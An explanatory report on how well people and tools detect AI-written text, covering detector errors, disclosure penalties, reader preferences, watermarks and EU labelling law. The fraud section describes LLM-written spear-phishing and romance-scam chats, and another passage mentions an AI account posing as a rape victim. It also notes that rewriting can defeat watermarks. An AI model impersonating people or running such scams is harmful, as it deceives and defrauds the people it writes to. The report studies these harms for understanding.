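A student's risk of being wrongly flagged grows with each essay checked. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human essays and a student submits 30 a year, the chance of at least one false flag is about 26%, assuming the risks are independent. In practice, the risk is probably concentrated among students whose usual style resembles an LLM's.

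Earlier research found that detectors flagged non-native English writers more often than native ones. Autistic writers have reported the same problem, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes a test of this using Reddit posts. But the test used OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which is similar to the program that flagged 31 to 78% of human passages in Jabarian and Imas's study. Any bias in that detector may not exist in current commercial ones.

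#### Writing to avoid suspicion

Furze (2026) says in *AI;DR* that some students keep the version history of everything they write in case they have to prove it is theirs. Writers can also pay to have their work certified as human-made. The Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* describes one company that does this, ProudlyHuman. It checks text mainly with a combination of AI detectors and uses a human reviewer for unclear cases, so a writer whom detectors wrongly flag may also be refused a certificate.

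Writers may also avoid words and punctuation that readers associate with AI. *Contextuality and Contradictions* argues that pressure to avoid them narrows the vocabulary people feel comfortable using. Hale (2026), in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, reports that professional content creators also worry about sounding like AI.

Common signs of AI writing are weak evidence against any single writer. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes appeared about twice as often in 2026 as in 2023 on webpages published since ChatGPT's release. But they still appeared only about once every 900 words, and many people use them.

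There is little direct evidence that suspicion changes how people write. In Tabach's experiment, the writers who expected a detector check did not differ from the others in any measured feature of behaviour or style. But nearly all of them relied on a chatbot's text, so the result does not show how people who do their own writing would respond.

### What people say about their own ability

Most Americans want to be able to recognise AI content, but about half doubt that they can. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, with answers weighted to match the adult population. The questions covered pictures, video and text together, and 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made them. Only 12% were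 extremely or very confident that they could, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% were not too or not at all confident.

Seven weeks later, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reported that 57% of 1,509 American adults were at least somewhat confident, compared with 47% in the Pew survey. The gap is too large to be sampling error alone. The different answer options probably explain some of it, since Verasight offered "not sure" and Pew did not. Pew also asked about confidence alongside the question about importance, which may have made people more cautious. Whether a survey finds that most Americans feel able to spot AI content therefore depends partly on how it asks.

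The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), based on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found trust in news at its lowest since measurement began in 2015. Falling trust does not measure suspicion about authorship, because people who distrust the news might be quicker to suspect AI but might equally suspect bias or carelessness.

Surveys like these are good evidence of what people want and how confident they feel, but poor evidence of how well they detect AI text, because confidence was often only weakly related to accuracy in the experiments described earlier.

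One reason people overestimate their ability to spot AI text is that they rarely learn of their mistakes. Suppose someone reads 100 AI texts in a month, notices 10 and wrongly suspects 10 human ones. They don't know they missed the other 90, and nobody corrects the false alarms, so they remember 20 apparent successes. They could therefore feel quite sure of spotting AI text after detecting only 10% of it.

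Surveys also cannot show whether people would think to judge a text's origin without being asked. Pollsters could at least measure how well people judge when asked, by following the confidence question with a few texts of known origin. But they would need separate samples for text, images and video to show which kind of content people had in mind when they answered the confidence question.

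## Effects on readers who do not notice

Mistaking AI text for human writing may be harmless, as when someone enjoys a poem without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. The mistake can do harm when the text is false, like the Reddit whistleblower's confession, or when it is honest but gives the wrong impression of the sender, like an apology the sender put no thought into. Researchers have measured wrong impressions of the sender most thoroughly, because they can show everyone the same text and change only what they say about its author.

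### What readers think of the sender

Zhu and Molnar's experiment, described in the first section, also shows how much readers' opinions of a sender depend on believing that the sender wrote the message. ChatGPT wrote every message, so the groups differed only in what the researchers told them about the author. Participants imagined receiving an email from Alex, who was a friend saying thank you, a nanny or data analyst applying for a job, or a colleague giving feedback. They rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, on which 0 is the average for all participants.

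| What participants heard about the email | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The disclosure penalty, the drop from 0.39 to −0.94, is very large for a psychology experiment. A randomly chosen person from the "Alex wrote every word" group would rate Alex higher than one from the "chatbot" group about 88% of the time. Participants who knew about the chatbot called Alex lazy and insincere.

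The "could be either" group put the chance of AI at about 19%, by the weighted-average formula from the first section. Zhu and Molnar call this group's impressions overly positive, since 46% of participants had recently used AI for their own messages. But the 46% is the share of participants who used a chatbot to write or edit at least one message in two weeks. Messages written entirely by a chatbot must be a much smaller share of all messages, so 19% might even be too high.

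The ratings from participants who were told nothing rule out a suspicion of AI authorship above about 6%, but the true share of wholly AI-written personal messages in November 2024 may have been lower than that. If so, it was generally reasonable to assume that a person had written a personal message, even though that assumption badly misled these participants about Alex.

Seven months later, Zhu and Molnar repeated the experiment with 654 more Americans and new messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. Participants also estimated how much time and mental effort the sender had put in, and how well the message reflected the sender's real feelings. Those who knew about the chatbot gave lower estimates on all three. Those told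 nothing about how the message was written credited the sender with as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer received.

In the researchers' analysis, ratings of mental effort and of whether the message reflected real feelings accounted for the whole penalty. This is plausible, but the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who already disliked the sender might have rated everything lower.

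Frequent AI users were no more suspicious than other people. They did judge the sender slightly less harshly when they knew about the chatbot.

#### Who gains and who loses

A parent who reads a warm, careful letter from a nanny applicant may take it as evidence that the applicant is warm and careful, but the letter is much weaker evidence if anyone can produce one with AI in ten seconds. Molnar says in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that some employers already give cover letters less weight and rely more on recommendations. But the experiments used imaginary senders and measured opinions, so they do not show how often parents or employers choose the wrong person because of a wrong impression.

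Honest senders also lose out, because admitting to AI use loses them goodwill that senders who keep quiet almost never lose. If, for example, being found out loses a sender three times as much goodwill as admitting it at the start, keeping quiet loses less on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. In these experiments, readers hardly suspected anyone. People who cannot or will not use AI must compete with polished messages that readers credit to the sender's own skill.

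In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), researchers attached a note saying that AI had helped with parts of a message. The note made a sender who apologised seem less warm, but it also made a sender who blamed the reader for a bad meeting seem less cold. Readers apparently treated the wording as weaker evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. So a reader who doesn't know that AI wrote an angry message may think too badly of the sender.

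The penalty also depends on how much the sender relied on AI. Zhu and Molnar tested the extreme case, in which the sender changed nothing. They cite an earlier experiment in which readers forgave an apology more easily if the sender had used AI only to translate it or correct the grammar. Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon asked professionals about a manager's emails with low, medium or high AI assistance. They found that medium and high assistance put the manager's trustworthiness at risk, although readers thought the emails looked professional, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*

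### What readers enjoy

Fiction readers usually care more about the story than about the author's sincerity, and many of them like AI fiction. In *Bot or not* (Cambridge University Press, August 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 adults to read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, and sometimes this was false.

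Readers preferred the AI stories, and they also preferred whatever they believed a person had written. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing in a human author added about 3%. If the two effects simply add up, quality ratings would look roughly like this, with the lowest set at 100:

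| | Readers told AI wrote it | Readers told a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Story by a person | 100 | 103 |
| Story by ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

On these figures, ChatGPT's stories would still have led if labeled honestly, scoring 106 against 103 for human stories labeled as human. The AI label made much less difference here than in Zhu and Molnar's experiments. One likely reason is that readers can judge a story's quality from the story itself, whereas a friend's sincerity depends on what the friend did. Six stories are too few to show that ChatGPT generally writes better fiction than people, and stories by three other human authors might have reversed the result.

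Sears and Weisberg then gave 905 other people two stories on the same theme, one human and one AI, and asked which was which. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports accuracy of about 40% in one test and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower result, which makes readers seem less accurate than they were across both tests.

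Guessing would rarely produce the lower result, 39% before rounding, which is nearly five standard errors below 50% if about half of the 905 people took each test. These readers noticed a difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the judges did with GPT-4.5 in the chat tests. Weisberg suggests that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who assumes this and prefers the ChatGPT story will credit it to a person.

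Readers who said they knew a lot about AI did better at telling the stories apart, but readers who knew a lot about fiction did not.

#### Poems and other blind tests

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found the same pattern in a 2024 study of poetry. They showed people poems by famous writers, from Shakespeare to T. S. Eliot, and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a poem 46.6% of the time, and they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the real ones. Other participants rated the AI poems higher.

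The likely reason is that the AI poems were simple. Readers with little experience of poetry could follow them, and mistook the difficulty of the famous poems for a machine's incoherence. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes one participant who complained that Eliot's lines made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings. Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet whose work was in the study, was untroubled and said that anyone who liked an AI poem had a good experience, whoever wrote it.

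In two smaller tests with newer models, readers also rated AI stories higher. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave 20 people two stories by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without saying who wrote them, and the AI stories scored slightly higher. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) tested very short stories on his blog. He reports that an AI story came top and that AI stories scored higher on average, though he warns that the test was not rigorous. One professional author who took it guessed the origin of five stories, got four wrong, and picked two AI stories as the best.

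Readers' training affects these preferences. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns author's voice, even experts prefer it* reports that, in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, many everyday readers preferred the AI stories from simple prompts that the writing experts had ranked below the human ones. But the specialists in Wang and colleagues' study leaned towards the AI text when they were unsure of its origin.

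#### The same text with an AI label

PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that Justin Berg of the University of Michigan, with Manav Raj and Rob Seamans, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants to study the effect of the label alone. In the experiments described below, ChatGPT wrote every poem and story. The researchers told some readers this and told others that the author was a poet or an earlier participant. Readers rated creativity, quality and enjoyment from 1 to 7.

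The overall result is a disclosure penalty, but the researchers' *Online Appendix* shows that it varied from one experiment to another.

| Texts | Participants | Ratings that fell significantly with the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Poems about regret, memory and impermanence | 1,342 | All three |
| Poems and prose with different moods | 2,755 | Enjoyment only |
| Stories by GPT-4 in the first or third person | 2,753 | All three |
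| Stories about people, animals or aliens | 2,739 | All three |

The result in the first row also depends on the statistical method. The penalty is clear when averaged over all six poems, but it did not appear in the regression the researchers used to compare experiments. They ran that experiment in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and suggest that attitudes may have changed once the novelty wore off.

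The penalty for AI authorship in creativity and enjoyment was smaller when the characters were aliens. Perhaps readers mind an AI author less when no human author could have lived through the events either.

Perceived effort mattered here too. In the experiment with aliens, once the researchers adjusted for how much effort readers thought the text had taken, those who believed ChatGPT wrote it gave slightly higher ratings. Like the recipients of Alex's emails, readers seem to reward the work they imagine someone put in.

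Berg and colleagues also tried describing the AI's abilities, making it seem more human, and saying that a person had worked with it. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes the bias against AI-generated creative writing as persistent. The researchers leave open whether it will last as AI writing becomes more common.

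These results are compatible with readers preferring AI stories. Sears and Weisberg compared different texts and found that readers liked ChatGPT's better. Berg and colleagues kept the text the same, changed the stated author, and found that readers liked it less when they thought ChatGPT had written it. Someone who doesn't notice AI text will therefore enjoy it without marking it down. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI label also lowered ratings of stories that people had written, so human authors lose some of their readers' goodwill when they are falsely suspected of using AI.

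Readers say they prefer stories written by people, but their behaviour suggests they care less than they claim. In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 for a story in the style of the fiction writer Jason Brown and told half of 654 Americans that AI had written it. BahamasB2B's *Who Wrote It Better?* reports that most gave up as much time and money for the AI-labelled story as for the one credited to a person. The preference for human stories may be weak, or people may be curious enough about a story's ending to overlook its author.

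None of these experiments shows that enjoying AI fiction harms readers who believe a person wrote it. Some readers would feel cheated if they found out, and human authors may lose sales, but neither would mean that the reading experience was worse.

### What readers believe

The best direct test did not find that readers who miss AI authorship are more easily persuaded than readers who notice it. Such a difference seemed possible because an AI label that makes people think less of an author might also make them less willing to believe the author.

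Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

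The result makes sense for arguments, because readers can weigh a reason for paying athletes without knowing who offered it. It probably does not extend to personal testimony. When University of Zurich researchers had an AI account post a comment as a rape victim, the comment's force depended on the victim being real, and readers would have known from an AI label that she was not. Product reviews and whistleblowers' confessions also depend on a real person's experience, so readers who miss AI authorship there lose information about whether the text is true.

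The word "expert" may also have reassured people. A label reading "written by a chatbot" might have weakened the messages more.

*LLM or Human?* reviews other experiments in which labels affected readers' opinions of the author more than their opinions of the text. In one, readers trusted the content equally whatever the label, but thought creators who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. In a series of 13 experiments, admitting to AI use reduced trust in people and organisations. Some readers also turn against the text. In another experiment, participants preferred AI answers to human ones until they learned the source.

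Experiments in which readers guess who wrote a text are harder to interpret than experiments that label texts at random. If readers agree less with text they attribute to an LLM, the suspicion may have lowered their agreement, or they may have attributed the text to an LLM because they already disliked its argument. In *A moral Turing test* (Google DeepMind, 2026), for example, participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or an LLM had written each one, and said whether they agreed. Their guesses were better than chance but right less than 75% of the time, and they had no overall preference for either source.

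An authorship label can sway even people judging something fairly technical. For *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton CDH, 2025), researchers at Princeton University asked 556 people whether a human original or an AI's attempt better captured a particular writing style, and sometimes swapped the labels. People rated the same text differently depending on its label. LLMs given the same task also favoured whichever text was labelled as human.

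#### Trust in research summaries

*LLM or Human?* shows how AI editing can increase trust without making the content more reliable. The researchers took abstracts from machine learning papers published before ChatGPT and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, either rewrite each one or write a new one from the full paper. They recruited 69 people with a background in the field, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. Half knew which abstracts the model had written or edited, and the others had to guess.

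Readers rated abstracts edited by the LLM highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and those written entirely by the LLM lowest. Some of the trust questions concerned the research itself, such as whether the reader expected it to be of high quality, but the LLM's edits had changed only the wording. Readers who don't realise that an LLM edited an abstract may therefore assume the research was done more carefully because the abstract is better written.

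The low ratings for wholly AI-written abstracts suggest that readers can dislike AI text without recognising it, but half the participants knew who wrote the abstracts, which could also have lowered the ratings. The study had 69 participants, so each half gave only about 35 ratings of each kind of abstract. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than the models scientists use now, and a current model might write abstracts that readers trust as much as the edited ones.

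*LLM or Human?* cites earlier tests in which LLMs overstated research findings and produced medical summaries that contradicted the evidence. A doctor who relied on such a summary would be misled whether or not they knew an LLM had written it. Knowing might prompt the doctor to check the original paper, but it might also lead them to discard an accurate summary. In this experiment, readers' beliefs about authorship affected their ratings of clarity and credibility even though their guesses were no better than chance, so suspicion would have steered them away from good and bad abstracts alike.

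### Fraud

Fraud does the clearest harm, because the message is false and the victim loses money. But people fell for scams long before LLMs, so blaming a loss on unnoticed AI text requires showing that the text made the scam more effective or that the scam would not have reached the victim without it.

Evidence on phishing suggests that AI now matches skilled human scammers. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. Some got ordinary phishing emails, while others got emails that human experts or LLMs had tailored to them using public information.

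| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| LLM, fully automated | 54% |
| LLM with human help | 56% |

People clicked on the LLMs' emails as often as on the experts', and over four times as often as on the ordinary emails. Most of that advantage probably came from tailoring, since the experts' emails did equally well. With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the automated emails could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. A click also isn't usually enough to cause a loss, because the victim still has to enter a password or send money.

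In a romance scam, the scammer chats with the victim for weeks to build affection before asking for money or proposing a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of these operations and estimated that 87% of the labour is routine chat that an LLM could take over. The interviews also indicated that scam organisations already use LLMs widely.

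The researchers then had volunteers chat for a week with human operators and with an LLM, without knowing that one partner was a machine. Participants trusted the LLM more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. A week of conversation did not put the participants off the LLM, which fits the results of the 15-minute chat tests. The trial was small and the request harmless, so it does not show that an LLM would get more money out of people than human operators would.

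AI's share of fraud losses is unknown because official figures do not separate scams that used AI-written messages from the rest. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI's annual report, including about $672 million to romance and similar confidence scams and $70 million to phishing. Many victims never report a loss, and phishing often leads to a larger theft that the FBI counts under another heading.

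AI could increase losses from scams without making any single message more convincing. Suppose a scammer can hold 20 conversations a day. An LLM that lets the same scammer hold 200, with the same share ending in a payment, would produce ten times as many victims. Experiments that compare one AI message with one human message don't measure this effect.

Recognising AI text would also give victims only limited protection against scams. Many honest companies use AI to write to their customers, so a bank's genuine fraud warning may sound AI-written, and a scammer can type a message by hand. AI authorship is much stronger evidence of fraud in a romance, where the scam depends on the victim believing that a particular person is writing. A customer who gets an unexpected email from a bank can check it more reliably by phoning the number on their card than by studying the prose.

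## How much detection can be expected of ordinary users

A bank customer can phone to check one suspicious email, but nobody can investigate everything they read. If someone scrolls through 150 posts a day, spending an extra half minute checking each one for signs of AI would take 75 minutes a day, or more than 450 hours a year.

Spending longer on each post would help the reader little. In Loth and colleagues' news study, participants who took longer over a fragment caught roughly 8.6 percentage points more of the AI text. If 15 of the 150 posts read in a day were AI-written, and the extra time caused the whole difference, the reader would catch about 1.3 more of them. Each additional catch would take nearly an hour, and the reader would probably suspect some human posts as well.

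Any rule for ordinary users therefore has to say which texts deserve the effort. A check is worth making if

chance that the text is deceptive × loss if it is × chance that the check exposes it > cost of the reader's time

Whether a text is worth checking depends on how much the reader could lose. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, a half-minute check costs 17 cents. If a stranger asks for $2,000, the chance of fraud is 1% and a check would expose half of frauds, checking is worth $10, or half an hour of that person's time. If a bad recipe would waste $10 of ingredients, the same percentages make a check worth 5 cents, which is less than the half minute costs.

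Opinions differ on what kind of check to make and who should make it. Some researchers want to teach people to recognise AI text, while others want companies and governments to mark it. A third group wants readers to check claims regardless of who wrote them, and a fourth view is that authorship often doesn't matter.

### Teaching people to recognise AI text

Milička and colleagues argue in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* that people can learn to recognise AI text if they find out when they are wrong. They compare this skill with swimming. People who can't swim usually know it, but few people have tested whether they can recognise AI text, so most rely on intuition. A teacher who is wrongly confident may accuse an honest student.

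Feedback raised accuracy on pairs of texts to 65%, and Russell and colleagues' experts show that some people can do much better. Feedback also seems to have helped the worst readers. In the group without it, several participants were almost consistently wrong, probably because they kept applying a mistaken rule. Nobody in the feedback group did this.

Even with those gains, readers are too inaccurate to act on their judgments in daily life. An accuracy of 65% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts. If one text in ten is AI-written, an "AI" verdict from such a reader is right only about 15% of the time. Nobody has shown that a short course can produce experts, and the expert's failure on o1-pro shows that even a very good reader can lose the skill when a new model comes out.

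The better argument for training is that it can teach people when not to trust their own judgment. The title of Milička and colleagues' paper ends "or at least learn when they can't". A teacher who has just misjudged eight of twenty texts has a good reason not to accuse a student based on style alone. This takes less time to learn than detecting AI text and should stay useful longer, because it does not depend on the style of one model.

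*Signs of AI writing*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, is a long list of habits that editors have found in chatbot text, with examples from real articles. One habit is inflating the importance of ordinary things, such as calling the founding of a statistics office a "pivotal moment". Volunteers update the list as the models change. In October 2026 they reported that common signs in new AI text included leftover formatting code, vague claims of connection between subjects, and disclaimers about which sources were available.

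The same guide tells editors not to rely too much on their own judgement or solely on AI detectors, and links to a quiz they can use to test themselves. The volunteers point out that many of the listed habits occur in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction, and that some may not be signs of AI writing outside Wikipedia. Someone who applied the list to a local newspaper could easily wrongly accuse people of using AI.

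### Wikipedia's restriction on AI-written articles

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors voted 40 to 2 to bar people from using LLMs to write or rewrite articles on the English-language site, according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. The previous guideline had prohibited only using LLMs to write new articles from scratch. Editors may still use an LLM to suggest corrections to their own writing, if it adds no content, and to help translate articles from a language they know well enough to check the result.

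Wikipedia's stated reason for the policy is that LLM text often breaks its main content rules. Workload also mattered. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* described editors as "being overwhelmed" by reports about LLMs. In Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026), Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, said that an AI agent can run 24 hours a day and do far more damage than a human editor. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

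Critics disagree about whether the rule is strict enough. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that it isn't. Others worry that editors will punish people who happen to write like a chatbot, so the guidelines warn reviewers not to act on style alone.

A rough calculation supports that warning. The volunteers' *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* puts the accuracy of heavy LLM users at about 90%. Suppose such an editor catches 90% of AI articles and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had a part in about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024. At that rate, 1,000 new articles would include 50 by AI and 950 by people. The editor would flag 45 of the AI articles and 95 of the human ones, so only about a third of the flagged articles would be AI-written.

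Unlike ordinary readers, editors can look up an article's sources and its author's other edits, and discuss doubtful cases with people who have seen hundreds of others. Since September 2026, the site's editing page has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. A few thousand experienced editors can therefore check articles for millions of readers.

The arrangement depends on volunteers with the time and the power to remove text. A restaurant review site or a family group chat has no such volunteers. Cheats can also paste plain text without the hidden data, and editors probably miss AI text that someone has carefully reworked.

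### Why some researchers would stop relying on readers

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues for moving the burden of detection away from the public. The researchers showed 1,276 people real and AI-generated images, audio and video, but no text, in an online survey designed to resemble a news feed. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall, with averages ranging from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for video with sound.

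Participants correctly identified 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of the synthetic ones, because they tended to call items real. Their d′ was only about 0.1. Those who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, compared with 51.1% for those who had not known about it. The researchers conclude that human perception is no longer a suitable defence against deceptive media, and that any training in spotting flaws will lose its value as the flaws disappear.

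This conclusion fits most of the evidence in the earlier sections about ordinary readers of text. It does not fit practised readers, who can still do what the researchers consider hopeless, although most people will never get that much practice. The researchers acknowledge that their study removed captions, comments and any chance to look up a source. Their result therefore covers only what people can judge by looking and listening, while people outside the laboratory can also use context and check sources.

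Loth and colleagues reach a similar view from their news experiments. People more familiar with fake news were more inclined to suspect that a text was machine-written (a correlation of 0.20), but they were hardly any more accurate. Awareness campaigns might therefore make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Loth and colleagues want AI companies to mark their output, platforms to slow readers down, teachers to train people to doubt their own confidence, and lawmakers to require disclosure. They describe these as directions to test, since their study tried none of them.

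### How watermarks and signed labels work

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company builds into its models' output. In one common method for text, a secret key and the preceding words split the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", each time the LLM chooses a token. The LLM is slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Somebody writing without the key picks green about half the time by chance, so a program with the key can check for an excess of green tokens. In a Google trial of 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, users rated watermarked and unwatermarked text as equally good.

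For a text of n tokens, the excess in standard deviations is

z = 2 × (green share − 50%) × √n

The table supposes that the LLM picks green tokens 65% of the time.

| Text | Green share | z | Human texts that would score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 65% | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 65% | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 200 tokens, with the pattern lost from half | 57.5% | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 |

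A watermark in a long, unedited answer is strong evidence that an LLM wrote it. Rewriting that destroys half the pattern weakens the evidence as much as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. Changing one word can also spoil the pattern in the next few, because the preceding words determine which words are green. Watermarks are weaker in factual text, since an LLM that has to give a date or a name cannot pick a green word instead.

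A signed label is a record attached to a file, showing for example that an AI program produced an image and when. The program also attaches a code calculated from the file's contents and signed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has changed the file or the record since. C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, is the only technology that currently meets the EU's description of such a label, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

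Both methods suit images better than text. An image file has room for a label, and a watermark can alter millions of pixels too slightly for anyone to see. People usually copy and paste text, which leaves any signed label behind, and every word is visible. They also often rewrite AI text before sending it, whereas most people who post an AI image do little more than crop it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the law, reflects this difference. Companies that sign it must use both methods for images, audio, video and text in document files, but only a watermark for free-form text. They need not mark very short text.

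In *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way …*, Tewari (2025), a statistician at the University of Michigan, argues that watermarks work only if AI companies cooperate, and that someone who wants to deceive can choose an AI tool that doesn't add them. Tewari adds that a detection tool has to be public to be useful, but a public tool also helps people evade it, because a cheat could keep rewriting an essay until the tool stopped finding the watermark.

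Under the Code, companies may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts because it is less reliable. Someone who receives a suspicious letter may therefore be unable to check it, even if it has a watermark.

#### What a missing label means

People may trust unlabelled text more as they see labels more often. Suppose that 30% of posts are AI-written and that human posts are never labelled. An unlabelled post then has a 30% chance of being AI-written if no AI posts are labelled, an 18% chance if half are, and a 4% chance if nine in ten are.

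A reader who trusts unlabelled posts more would then be right on average. But the remaining 4% would include most of the people with a reason to hide their use of AI, such as scammers. Honest users would face the disclosure penalty. Only a few AI posts carry labels now, so the lack of a label is almost no evidence that a person wrote the post.

### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest labelling rules in force in Europe. Its Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, set a deadline of 2 December for older AI systems to mark their output, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. So all of the duties in this table now apply.

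| Duty | Who has it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious | Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Companies that provide generative AI | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes (realistic AI images, audio or video) | Organisations and people who use AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |
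| Visibly label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Organisations and people who use AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |

The duty to label text has a large exception. A publisher needs no label if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance of the text, or if an editor controls and takes responsibility for it. A spelling check does not count as review. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking any of the rules. National authorities handle most enforcement.

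Most of the texts described in earlier sections would not carry these visible labels. An email to a friend needs no label because it is not published. The Act does not apply to people who post AI text for private reasons, which probably includes someone like the Reddit whistleblower unless they regularly earn money from it. Most AI-assisted newspaper articles would need no label if an editor had reviewed them properly. Fraudsters will ignore the labelling rules.

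The duty to mark output applies more widely, because it falls on the companies that make the tools, including foreign companies whose output people use in the EU. It does not cover standard editing such as grammar correction, or source code. The mark is designed for software to read, so it helps ordinary readers only if a browser, email program or social media platform checks for it and displays a notice.

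Other governments have set different rules. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to put visible labels on text and images, and require platforms to look for hidden labels and flag content they suspect is AI-generated. Platforms will wrongly flag some human writing, because they have to guess when a post carries no label. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text, which leaves readers to detect AI text on their own.

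### Do labels, detectors and pauses help readers?

Most people believe labels, but the experiments in the previous section suggest that labels change readers' opinions of the author more than their response to an argument. Labels are therefore useful on a reference letter or dating profile, where the reader wants to learn about a person, but they offer little protection against a misleading argument.

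Readers could also run texts through an AI detector. Someone with a serious reason to find out who wrote a 500-word article should trust a good commercial detector over their own impression. But detectors are least reliable on short texts, which make up most of a social media feed, and readers must already suspect a text before they think to check it. A program that checked every post automatically would not depend on their suspicion, but it would also wrongly flag many more human posts. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a user who sees 150 human posts a day would get a false warning on most days.

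Loth and colleagues suggest that platforms show a short message, or make people wait briefly, before they share a post. The studies of reading time described earlier suggest that this might help, but none of them tested a prompt on a real platform, and people may learn to click past a message they see every day. The total delay also depends on how often people have to wait. A five-second wait before each of 150 posts would take 12.5 minutes a day, while the same wait before sharing two posts would take ten seconds.

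### Checking claims and sources instead

People who check whether a text is true do not need to know who wrote it. *As Good as a Coin Toss* recommends teaching people to compare sources and check facts, and Ramos recommends reading carefully with verification in mind, particularly online. These habits work on falsehoods from people as well as from LLMs, and they will not go out of date when a new model writes in a different style.

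Checks on identities and facts exposed the Reddit hoax and "Margaux Blanchard", which supports this approach. Ordinary readers also seem better at judging whether a text is true than whether AI wrote it. In Loth and colleagues' study, participants recognised 68.1% of false news but only 58.4% of AI-written content. The two figures come from different mixes of text, so the gap is only suggestive, but it makes sense that people know more about the world than about how LLMs write.

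Checking takes longer than reading, though. Looking up one claim in each of 150 posts a day, at two minutes each, would take five hours. In practice people can check only what they are about to act on or pass on, such as a request for money, medical advice or an accusation against a named person. The same limit applies to recognising AI text, but a successful fact check shows whether a claim is true, which judging that AI wrote it does not.

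Some texts also contain nothing to check, such as a stranger's account of an illness or a bad employer that leaves out every name and date. Readers can decide not to act on such an account until somebody provides evidence, which takes none of their time. But if readers become stricter, genuine whistleblowers will lose support, even though they often have good reasons to stay anonymous.

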